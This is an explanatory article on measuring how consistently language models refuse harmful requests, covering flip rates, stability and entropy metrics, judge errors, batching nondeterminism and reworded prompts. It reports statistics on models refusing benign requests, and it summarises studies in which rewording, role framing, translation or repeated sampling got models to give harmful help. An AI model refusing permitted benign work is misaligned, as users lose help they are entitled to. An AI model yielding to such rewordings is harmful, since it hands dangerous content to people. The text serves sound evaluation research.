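# Measuring how consistent a language model's safety behaviour is across prompts

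## What is measured, and why an average refusal rate is not enough

Safety training teaches a chat model to decline certain requests, such as requests for malware, and to answer the rest. This behaviour is consistent to the degree that the model gives the same kind of answer, refusal or compliance, when a user repeats a prompt, rewords it or makes another request of the same sort. Researchers measure consistency because safety tests usually report only the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which does not show how consistent the model is. They measure it from the model's answers or from numbers inside the model, and use the results to compare a safety-trained model with further-trained versions of it.

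### How a model arrives at an answer

A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network takes the whole text so far, including the prompt and the partial answer, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, giving a token with logit z a probability proportional to e^z. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (the temperature setting controls how random the draw is), adds it to the text and starts the next step. Because the draw is random, the model can refuse a prompt on one occasion and comply with the same prompt on the next.

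Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to the logits. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all chat models, every token position has a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds its result to that list, and the logits are computed from the list after the last layer. Gradients are used in training to adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on. A gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss, a measure of error on some text, would change if that weight changed slightly. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights against the gradient.

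Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to train a model to refuse requests, and others use it later to adapt the model to their own work. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes fewer computing resources. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

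Either kind of training can change safety behaviour a lot. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 3 7B at its published training stages, using harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set. The base model gave harmful help in 39.0% of its final answers. This rate fell to 3.0% after fine-tuning on example answers, then rose to 3.9% after two further stages.

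### What a safety test records

This kind of test needs a set of harmful requests, meaning requests that the testers think a model should refuse, and a judge (a person, a rule or another model) to label the answers. For example, in *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) pooled 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and used a language model to sort each answer into refusal, partial compliance (limited information with caveats) or compliance. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which the judge labels the answer as compliance. The term is used even when the testers make the requests directly, without any attack.

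In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability of success across a whole population of harmful requests, under stated conditions and a stated definition of success. The test set is a sample from that population, and the judge is an often highly imperfect stand-in for the definition. Changing the judge can therefore change the ASR even when the model stays the same. When Larsen had two judges label the same answers from two models, the judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers.

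An ASR is also an average over prompts. Each prompt has its own compliance probability, which is the chance that the model complies when given that exact prompt once. Very different sets of these probabilities can have the same average.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each comply with 5% of harmful requests. Model A has a 5% chance of complying with each prompt, while model B always complies with the same 5% of prompts and never with the rest. A test with one answer per prompt gives about 5% for both, and its results cannot distinguish them.

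If the tester asks every prompt ten times, the chance that model A refuses a given prompt every time is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so A will comply at least once on about 40% of prompts. B will comply on the same 5% as before. This calculation treats the ten answers as independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption to estimate failure rates from repeated answers, but calls it a practical approximation because server conditions can correlate the answers, in which case the stated uncertainty is too small.

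The average refusal rate is enough to predict how often a model will comply when each prompt is asked once. Given a million harmful prompts drawn from the same population as the test set, both models will comply about 50,000 times. The difference between them matters to a user who keeps trying. 59 attempts at any prompt give a 95% chance of success against model A, but retrying doesn't help against model B, which always refuses 95% of prompts and always complies with the rest. The difference also matters to the developer, who can find B's failures in a single pass and reproduce them at will, while each pass over A turns up a different 5%.

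A short identity lies behind the example. Write q_i for the compliance probability of prompt i and p for the mean of the q_i. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of q_i between prompts + mean of q_i(1 − q_i) within prompts.

The left side is the variance of a single yes-or-no label on a randomly chosen prompt. On the right, the between-prompt part measures how much the compliance probability q_i varies across prompts, and the within-prompt part measures how unpredictable the answer is once the prompt is fixed. The two sides are equal because the variance of q_i is the mean of q_i² minus p², and the mean of q_i(1 − q_i) is p minus the mean of q_i², so they add up to p − p², or p(1 − p). For a 5% compliance rate, the total is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, regardless of how the probabilities are distributed across prompts. The table adds a model C, which falls between the two extremes, and gives the flip rate,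 which is the share of prompts whose label changes at least once in ten tries.

| Model | Compliance probabilities | Between prompts | Within prompts | Complied at least once in ten tries | Flip rate over ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 on every prompt | 0 | 0.0475 | 40% | 40% |
| B | 1 on 5% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.0475 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| C | 0.5 on 10% of prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.0225 | 0.0250 | 10% | 10% |

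With one answer per prompt, a tester can estimate the total variance but cannot separate the between-prompt part from the within-prompt part. Separating them requires several answers to each prompt. Latif and colleagues derive that if a tester averages K answers to each prompt, the variance of those averages is the between-prompt part plus the within-prompt part divided by K. With ten answers per prompt, this variance is 0.00475 for model A and still 0.0475 for model B.

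Real evaluations show the same pattern in milder form. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards institute's statistical guide to AI evaluation, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered each question more consistently on the task about small tables than on the one about logical fallacies, but their results varied more from question to question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on CRUXEval, a programming test. Most of the variance was between questions at a low temperature and within questions at a higher one, with a similar total. These tests measure correctness, and Wang leaves open whether the findings apply to other kinds of test. Some direct evidence on harmful requests comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, who gave a model 100 of them at a range of temperatures. The average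 success rate of a single try stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the entropy of the per-prompt probabilities, a measure of how widely they scatter over different values, rose greatly.

### Three kinds of consistency

Repeating an identical prompt is only one way to check whether a model behaves consistently, and results from one kind of check do not carry over to another.

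Consistency can be measured over repeated answers to one prompt, where only the random draw, or a setting that governs it, changes. Larsen took 20 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, at four temperatures. The model refused 83.1% of the time overall, but the answers to 32% of prompts did not all get the same label.

Safety behaviour can vary across wordings and contexts of one request, when the user wants the same thing but phrases it differently, or asks it later in a conversation, in another language or under other standing instructions. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) started from 66 prompts that GPT-4.1 refused and 65 that GPT-4o refused, and reworded each one 25 times. Only 5.3% of the reworded prompts for GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for GPT-4o drew partial or full compliance, but 31.8% and 27.7% of the original prompts had at least one rewording that did.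 If every original prompt had been equally likely to fail, as in model A, about 74% and 67% of them would have failed at least once in 25 rewordings. If all the failures had come from a few prompts that failed under every rewording, as in model B, only about 5% and 4% would have. The measured figures lie between these estimates, with the failures clustered on a minority of prompts.

A model may refuse harmful requests more often on one subject than on another. In Heverin's test, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never complied with reworded requests for malware code, but when asked for ransomware text, such as ransom notes, GPT-4o complied at least partly 16% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. Such variation isn't necessarily a fault, because some requests in any test set are less clearly harmful than others and a sensible policy would treat them differently.

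The identity extends to all three. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) splits the total variance of a model's responses into differences between intents, differences between wordings of one intent, and differences between repeated answers to one wording, and Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, derive a similar three-part split for test scores. For compliance it reads:

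p(1 − p) = variance between requests + mean variance between wordings of a request + mean variance between repeated answers to a wording.

To estimate all three terms, a tester needs several wordings of each request and several answers to each wording. Heverin ran each rewording only once, so some of the failures that look like effects of wording may be due to chance. For the same reason, Romanou and colleagues, who report a simpler two-part split, treat their wording term as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

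The wordings must also ask for the same thing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes this a formal condition of the split, requiring all variants of a prompt to measure the same construct. This is hard to achieve with harmful requests. Heverin intended the rewordings to preserve the request, but some asked for a high-level or conceptual description instead of working detail. A model that refuses to give the detail but gives the description may be making a reasonable distinction.

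### Consistency is not safety

A model that complies with every harmful request is perfectly consistent. Its compliance probabilities all equal 1, so its flip rate and every term of the variance split are zero. They are also zero for a model that refuses every harmful request. The size of the variance doesn't show whether a model mostly complies or mostly refuses either, because p(1 − p) is the same for compliance rates of 5% and 95%.

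*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates the two properties by dividing a model's error into squared bias, which comes from consistently wrong answers, and variance. It defines error-incoherence as the share of the error that is variance. Under squared error, if refusal is the right answer, a prompt with compliance probability q has an error of q, made up of q² squared bias and q(1 − q) variance. Models A and B then have the same error, 0.05, so they are equally safe on average, but B is more consistent because its error-incoherence is 0 and A's is 0.95.

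A low compliance rate on harmful requests is not sufficient either, since a model can achieve it by refusing everything. A test therefore also needs benign requests, which the model should answer. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* sets out the four possible outcomes, which are refusing or answering a harmful request and refusing or answering a benign one. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent four open models 100 harmful requests and 100 benign ones on matching themes. They measured the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on benign ones. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the benign ones, a gap of 0.82. When they encoded the same requests, it refused 99% of both, and the gap disappeared. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests and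 30% of the encoded benign ones. A test with only the encoded harmful requests would therefore rate Llama slightly above Qwen, and would not show that Llama refused nearly all the benign requests too.

It is less clear whether models that refuse more benign requests are also safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) across 21 open models between the rate of refusing benign prompts and the rate of producing unsafe content in reply to harmful ones. One model, Airavata 7B, refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. An earlier comparison of 25 models on the benchmark OR-Bench, cited in *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, found a strong correlation (0.878) between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones. The two results conflict less than they appear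 to, because the studies measured different things. The OR-Bench comparison correlated two refusal rates, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas count a reply to a harmful prompt as a failure only if its content is unsafe, so a model can pass without refusing. The studies also tested different models. On either result, a tester cannot reliably infer how a model treats benign requests from how often it refuses harmful ones.

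The judge's instructions must also count unwarranted refusals as failures. Latif and colleagues tested a small reasoning model on 32 benign prompts before and after safety fine-tuning, and recorded 0% unsafe answers both times. Their rubric counted refusals as safe, so a model that refused all 32 prompts would have had the same score. They point out that the rubric could not have detected unwarranted refusals.

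## Consistency when the same prompt is asked many times

When a tester sends a model the same prompt again, the answer can differ because tokens are sampled at random, and sometimes because of rounding errors in the hardware. The judge can also give identical answers different labels.

### Why repeated answers differ

The temperature T divides every logit before the softmax, so a token with logit z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Suppose the first word can only be a refusing one or a complying one, and the refusing word's logit is higher by 1. The model then starts with the complying word 27% of the time at temperature 1, 19% at 0.7 and about 3% at 0.3. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Testers change the random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator used for sampling, to get a fresh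 answer. Under greedy decoding, changing the seed should make no difference.

In practice, greedy answers vary too. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.008, but starting with 1 and adding 0.0016 and then 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because rounding removes each small number in turn.

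Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. The rounding errors in one user's answer therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers this changing load the main reason nearly all model servers give varying outputs. Engineers can prevent this variation with batch-invariant kernels, chip code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes their use in SGLang, a program for serving models.

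The rounding errors are tiny. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change a greedy answer only when the top two tokens have almost the same score. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run put "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while another put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later token depends on the one that changed, so the rest of the answer can be quite different.

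Most of these differences do not affect whether the model refuses. Zhang and colleagues repeated their greedy tests of four open models and got exactly the same text for only 12% to 58% of answers, but the refusal label changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Some prompts are much less stable. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Chat, at temperature 0, to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. The model refused in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 in a later round. An outside tester cannot tell whether batching or something else in OpenAI's system caused the variation.

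### The Safety Stability Index and the flip rate

Larsen defines the Safety Stability Index (SSI) of a prompt as the share of its answers that carry the most common label:

SSI = max(refusals, partial answers, compliances) / number of answers.

In Larsen's study, one request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial compliances and 8 compliances in 20 tries. Partial compliance is the most common label, so the SSI is 9/20, or 0.45. The prompt also counts as a flip because its 20 labels are not all the same. In a set of 876 prompts, it adds 1/876, or 0.11 percentage points, to the flip rate. A prompt with 19 refusals and one partial compliance would add the same amount, although its SSI would be 0.95.

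With three labels, the SSI ranges from one third to 1. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its SSI is below 0.8, and acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the share of unstable prompts from 6.2% to 17.6%.

Both measures depend on how many answers the tester collects. If a model complies with a prompt 1% of the time and otherwise refuses, the prompt has a 5% chance of counting as a flip after five answers, 18% after 20 and 63% after 100. The SSI is too high in small samples because one label usually outnumbers the other by chance. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and complies the other half, the average SSI is 0.69 over five answers and 0.59 over 20, although the true share is 0.5. Comparisons between tests are therefore fair only if they use the same number of answers per prompt.

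### Larsen's study

Larsen sent the 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each temperature. This produced 20 answers per prompt from each model, or 70,080 in all. The table shows the results with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as the judge.

| Model | Refusals | Mean SSI | Flip rate, all 20 answers | Flip rate at temperature 0, five answers | Flip rate at temperature 1, five answers |
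|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.6% | 0.965 | 18.3% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2% | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 0.938 | 27.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The overall flip rates of 18% to 28% combine results from four temperatures, but a deployed model normally runs at one. Averaged over the four models, the flip rate at a single temperature rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, and the mean SSI falls from 0.977 to 0.942. Gemma refuses least often and is the most consistent, while Qwen 3 refuses most often and has the highest flip rate. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show that models can rank differently by consistency than by how often they refuse.

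A higher temperature makes answers less predictable but does not necessarily make models comply more often. Llama 3.1 8B complied least often at temperature 1 (3.0%), and Larsen suggests this may be because its answers were less coherent. Broadwater found that the average failure rates of three models changed little between temperatures 0 and 0.8, while the average for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8% to 3%.

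Much of the instability comes from requests for copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 100 of the 112 copyright prompts (89.3%) were unstable, with a mean SSI of 0.568 and a compliance rate of 45.9%. In the same analysis, 22% of the 118 hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable. Across all 876 prompts, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 14.3%, or about 125 prompts, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. Copyright requests therefore probably account for most of the unstable prompts, but their exact share is unclear because the category figures add up to more than 125. This weakens the study as evidence about dangerous requests, since it is debatable whether quoting a song or a book is harmful, and a model that offers a few lines or a summary could easily get the partial label.

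Larsen also reports that prompts with higher compliance rates have lower SSIs, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70 depending on the model, and concludes that models are less consistent on borderline requests. Part of this correlation follows from how the SSI is defined. If there are only two labels and the compliance rate c is below one half, refusal is the most common label and the SSI is 1 − c. The rank correlation is then −1 for any model, and even for randomly generated labels. The partial label weakens this relationship, since ten refusals and ten partial answers give a compliance rate of 0 and an SSI of 0.5. But the models refuse most of these prompts, so the relationship is strong for most of the data.

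Comparing the SSI with the wording of the prompts avoids this problem, and Larsen found weaker relationships there. Prompts with obviously harmful words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable (r = 0.18), and prompts of several sentences were slightly less stable (r = −0.21). Larsen presents these results as exploratory.

Some evidence suggests that larger commercial models also change their answers. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took benign and controversial prompts that a model had refused once and asked each four more times. Anthropic's Opus 5 gave a mixture of refusals and other answers to 10.1% of these prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol to 1.9%. These rates are not comparable with Larsen's, because Jordan re-asked only prompts that the model had already refused and left out the clearly harmful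 ones.

### How many flips come from the judge

A prompt counts as a flip if even one of its 20 labels differs from the rest, so a small error rate in the judge can create many false flips. If a model always refuses a prompt but the judge mislabels 1% of its answers at random, the prompt still has an 18% chance of counting as a flip.

Larsen had Claude and Llama 3.1 70B label the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but they would have agreed on about 71% by chance because both label most answers as refusals. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712), or 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance. The judges agreed least about compliance. Claude labelled 2,915 answers as compliance, but Llama 70B gave 1,417 of them the same label and called 940 of them refusals.

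When a model gives identical answers to a prompt, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and Claude labelled the answers inconsistently for 9 of those prompts (5.8%). For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only 1 of 643 prompts. At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 are therefore judging errors. The true number may be higher, since this check cannot detect errors on answers that differ slightly. Larsen ran Claude at its default temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

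Keeping only the answers on which both judges agreed reduced the average flip rate of these two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as the share of flips caused by judge errors. The filter can remove real changes in borderline answers, and it keeps errors that both judges make. It also leaves fewer answers per prompt, which by itself lowers the flip rate.

The flip rate also depends on how partial answers are counted. Across the four models, it averages 24.9% with three labels, 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and 11.4% if they count as refusals. So the models complied fully in some runs but not others on fewer than half of the flipping prompts, and on the rest their responses varied only between refusals and partial answers.

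*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that six models used as judges often reached different verdicts on the same input, and that they disagreed more on some safety criteria than on others. In Jordan's work, pairs of judges agreed on 97% to 99.7% of answers to a set of specially written questions, but on only 85% to 94% of answers in a test built from the prompts that had drawn mixed responses. The two sets contain different kinds of request, but the gap suggests that answers to prompts that draw mixed responses are also harder to judge.

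### Whether batching changes refusals

Batching can change an answer's wording, and Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested how often it also turns a refusal into compliance. Kadadekar gave models the same prompts alone and in batches of up to 32, always with greedy decoding. The main experiment used three small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to show whether safety answers changed more than others.

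The automatic scores changed for 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the ordinary questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 (27%) to be genuine. The rest were scoring errors, for example where the model had refused in different words. This lowers the estimated rate of genuine changes on the safety tests to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected figure for ordinary questions, so scoring errors may explain most of the apparent difference between the two. The corrected rate is uncertain because only one person did the review.

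A larger comparison of 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more than others. The rate of safety-label changes ranged from 0.00% to 2.39% across models, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 in the other direction. These scores came from automatic text matching, so they probably include the kind of errors that the manual review found. Models whose wording changed more often under batching also changed their safety labels more often (r = 0.909), so developers can use wording changes as a warning sign that is easy to measure.

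To check the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 of the prompts whose scores had changed in the main experiment. Using the standard serving software, 22 labels changed again, but no labels or text changed with batch-invariant kernels. The order of additions therefore explains the changes that recurred for these models and this hardware. This explanation is untested for large models on many chips.

### How many answers a prompt needs

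The number of answers to collect per prompt depends on what the tester wants to estimate. One is enough for an average refusal rate if there are plenty of prompts, since changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected new answers from 13 models and found that their overall refusal patterns stayed highly stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests four to eight times per model, the gap between harmful and benign refusal rates moved by only 0.01 to 0.06. Adding new prompts improves an average more than repeating old ones, because it reduces the error from variation both between prompts and within them. Comparisons between fine-tuned models need repeated answers for other reasons, discussed later.

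Finding a prompt's most common label takes a few answers. Larsen drew smaller samples from the 20 answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to each prompt. The most common label in the sample matched that of all 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts with one answer, 95.1% with three, 96.3% with five and 97.8% with ten. At a fixed temperature, one answer matched the majority label from five for 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment.

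If a tester picks one of a prompt's 20 answers at random, the chance that it has the most common label is the prompt's SSI. The 92.5% figure for one answer is therefore the mean SSI, not separate evidence of instability. The larger samples also come from the same 20 answers that define the majority, which makes agreement look better than it would with a fresh set.

Agreement with the majority is also a poor target for a safety test, because the majority label is still refusal for a prompt that the model complies with 20% of the time. At 95% confidence, three refusals in a row are compatible with any compliance probability up to 63%. Ten refusals lower this limit to 26%, and 20 lower it to 14%. Broadwater found that estimates of failure rates stabilised after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one compliance, a tester needs 299 answers if the compliance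 probability is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

A model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply if asked many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, 10,000 times each, at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests with a single greedy answer, and on 74.0% at least once in 10,000 sampled answers. The share rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for OLMo 3 7B. The ranking of Llama and Qwen reversed beyond about 1,000 answers per request, so the number of answers sampled can change which model looks safer.

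Judging errors have a large effect when a model answers each request 10,000 times. If the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a model that never gives harmful help would still appear to fail on about 63% of requests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, a model trained to score harmful answers, is fallible. The same judge marked far fewer requests for OLMo than for Llama, which suggests that the failures are not all judging errors. A tester reporting rare failures still needs to read the flagged answers, because there are few per prompt and each one can change the result.

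## Consistency when the same request is reworded or put in another context

A tester can make the same request in different words or another language, assign the model a different role, or change the conversation that comes before the request. If the answer changes, the model may be reacting to details that should not matter. But the new wording or context may also change what is being requested, in which case a different answer can be right.

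### When two prompts make the same request

Two prompts on the same topic can be different requests. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a prompt for usable content, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan then used a model to rewrite each prompt as a request to explain the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten prompts on all four tries. Jordan calculates that the number would have been only about 29 if the rewriting had made no difference. A tester who treated each original prompt and its rewrite as the same request would record nearly all the pairs as inconsistent, even though a model can reasonably explain how a scam works and decline to write the scam message.

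Prompts with nearly the same words can also make different requests. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes testing whether a model can distinguish commands it should carry out from commands it should only classify, translate or summarise. A model fails if it carries out a quoted command, or if it refuses a harmless translation because the quoted text resembles forbidden content.

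Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models similarly says Claude should identify "what is actually being asked" and avoid judging a request harmful from superficial features. It also says Claude should refuse some requests, such as those for help with making biological weapons, even when the user probably has a legitimate reason. This implies that the likely purpose can matter for other requests, so the same question may deserve different answers in different contexts.

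Two prompts can be treated as the same request if a fully cooperative answer to each would give the user the same thing. Jordan had pairs of models apply a roughly similar test, labelling prompts as asking either for something usable or only for an opinion or explanation. One pair agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 refused prompts. A different pair agreed on only 75.9% of 399 cases in which a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The criterion therefore seems hardest to apply to borderline prompts, which are also the most likely to be refused one time and answered another.

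Researchers differ in how strictly they check that a reworded prompt keeps its original meaning. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, had a Claude model compare each reworded harmful request with the original. It judged that 92% to 94% of the paraphrases and translations kept the intent, but only 82% of the versions phrased as indirect questions did, because some of these had become abstract. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used separate judgements of whether paraphrases kept the meaning, kept the task constraints, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers also read 50 paraphrases and found no changes of meaning. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, had people validate five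 paraphrases of each of 200 opinion questions. The last two studies are not about refusal, but testers could apply the same checks to harmful requests.

### Refusal Boundary Entropy

Heverin measures how mixed the answers to a prompt's rewordings are, using Shannon entropy. The Refusal Boundary Entropy (RBE) of a prompt is

RBE = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k,

where p_k is the share of answers with label k, and the labels are refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. If 24 of 25 rewordings draw a refusal and one draws full compliance, the RBE is −0.96 log₂ 0.96 − 0.04 log₂ 0.04 = 0.057 + 0.186, or 0.24 bits. It is 0 if all the answers have the same label, and reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits if the three labels are equally common.

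Like the flip rate, the RBE doesn't show whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. A prompt with 24 compliances and one refusal scores 0.24 bits, the same as a prompt with 24 refusals and one compliance, so the tester must also report the refusal rate.

Heverin used the measure on GPT-4.1 (2025) and GPT-4o (2024), which OpenAI has since replaced, so the rates below are of historical interest. The rewordings gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail requested, added limits, made the request hypothetical, or made it more conceptual. Heverin labelled the answers by hand and counted any partial or full compliance as an escape.

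| Model | Original prompts | Rewordings run | Partial compliance | Full compliance | Prompts with an escape | Pooled RBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66 | 1,649 | 28 | 59 | 21 | 0.346 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 1,625 | 16 | 55 | 18 | 0.293 |

The earlier comparison with independent failures showed that the escapes are concentrated in a minority of prompts. For both models, the affected prompts averaged about four escapes each, so a developer could learn more from studying those prompts than from the average escape rate.

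The pooled RBE depends only on the overall shares of the three labels, so it would be the same if the escapes were spread evenly over all the prompts. The RBE of each separate prompt does reflect how concentrated the escapes are. Its median is 0 for both models because fewer than half the prompts have any escape.

Heverin concludes from the lower pooled RBE that GPT-4o enforces refusals more tightly. The evidence for this is weak, because the models gave nearly the same number of fully compliant answers and the difference between 21 and 18 affected prompts could easily be due to chance.

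The escape rate depended strongly on the kind of content requested and less on the kind of rewording. It was zero for malware code, higher for keylogger code (7% for GPT-4o and 9% for GPT-4.1), and highest for ransomware text. The association between rewording type and outcome was weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.08 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-4.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of original prompts also affects the results. Heverin kept only prompts that the model had already refused, so the test can find refusals that turn into compliance but not the reverse. Because every original prompt starts with a refusal, the 5% escape rate is hard to compare with an ordinary attack success rate. The selection can also make chance look like an effect of wording. Suppose a model complies with a prompt 20% of the time, however the user words it. The prompt has an 80% chance of being refused at first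 and kept, and would then produce about five escapes in 25 rewordings. To rule this out, the tester has to repeat the original prompt as well.

### Separating wording from chance

Zhou and colleagues included such a control. They wrote 370 harmful requests in five ways (the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question) and sent them to five models at temperature 0. They also sent the original wording five times to two of the models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. No request that got a safe answer the first time got an unsafe one on repetition, although 98% of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in wording. Larsen found flip rates of 5% to 12% at temperature 0, but used smaller models, a third label for partial compliance and a judge that itself sampled at random.

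The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the model gave harmful help. The last column comes from a parallel test on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. It gives the share of these prompts that the model answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other wording.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | At least one of five | Unsafe only when reworded | Benign, refused only when reworded |
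|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% | 18.0% |

The most dangerous wording differed between models. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, six showed a statistically significant change in harmful help. Five were decreases, and the one increase was for GPT-4o mini on the Chinese translations. The averages stayed fairly steady because some requests became unsafe when reworded while others became safe. Changes on the benign prompts were similar in size, so rewording seems to make these models less predictable in both directions, though the harmful and benign prompts cover different topics.

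These failures also tend to fall on the same requests. If failures under the five wordings had been independent, 26% to 58% of requests would have failed at least once, depending on the model, but only 12% to 28% did. On average, testing one wording revealed 53% of the failures revealed by testing all five, and testing three revealed 85%. Zhou and colleagues caution that their five wordings are not a sample of all possible ones. Adding a sixth could raise but not lower the share of requests that fail at least once, so comparisons between models are fair only if they use the same set of wordings.

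Changes in intent explain little of the result. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the rewordings that preserved the intent, the share of requests that failed at least once fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3. The same judge decided whether the intent was preserved and whether the answer was harmful, so anything it consistently missed would affect both decisions. The repetition test also does not rule out judging errors that depend on the wording.

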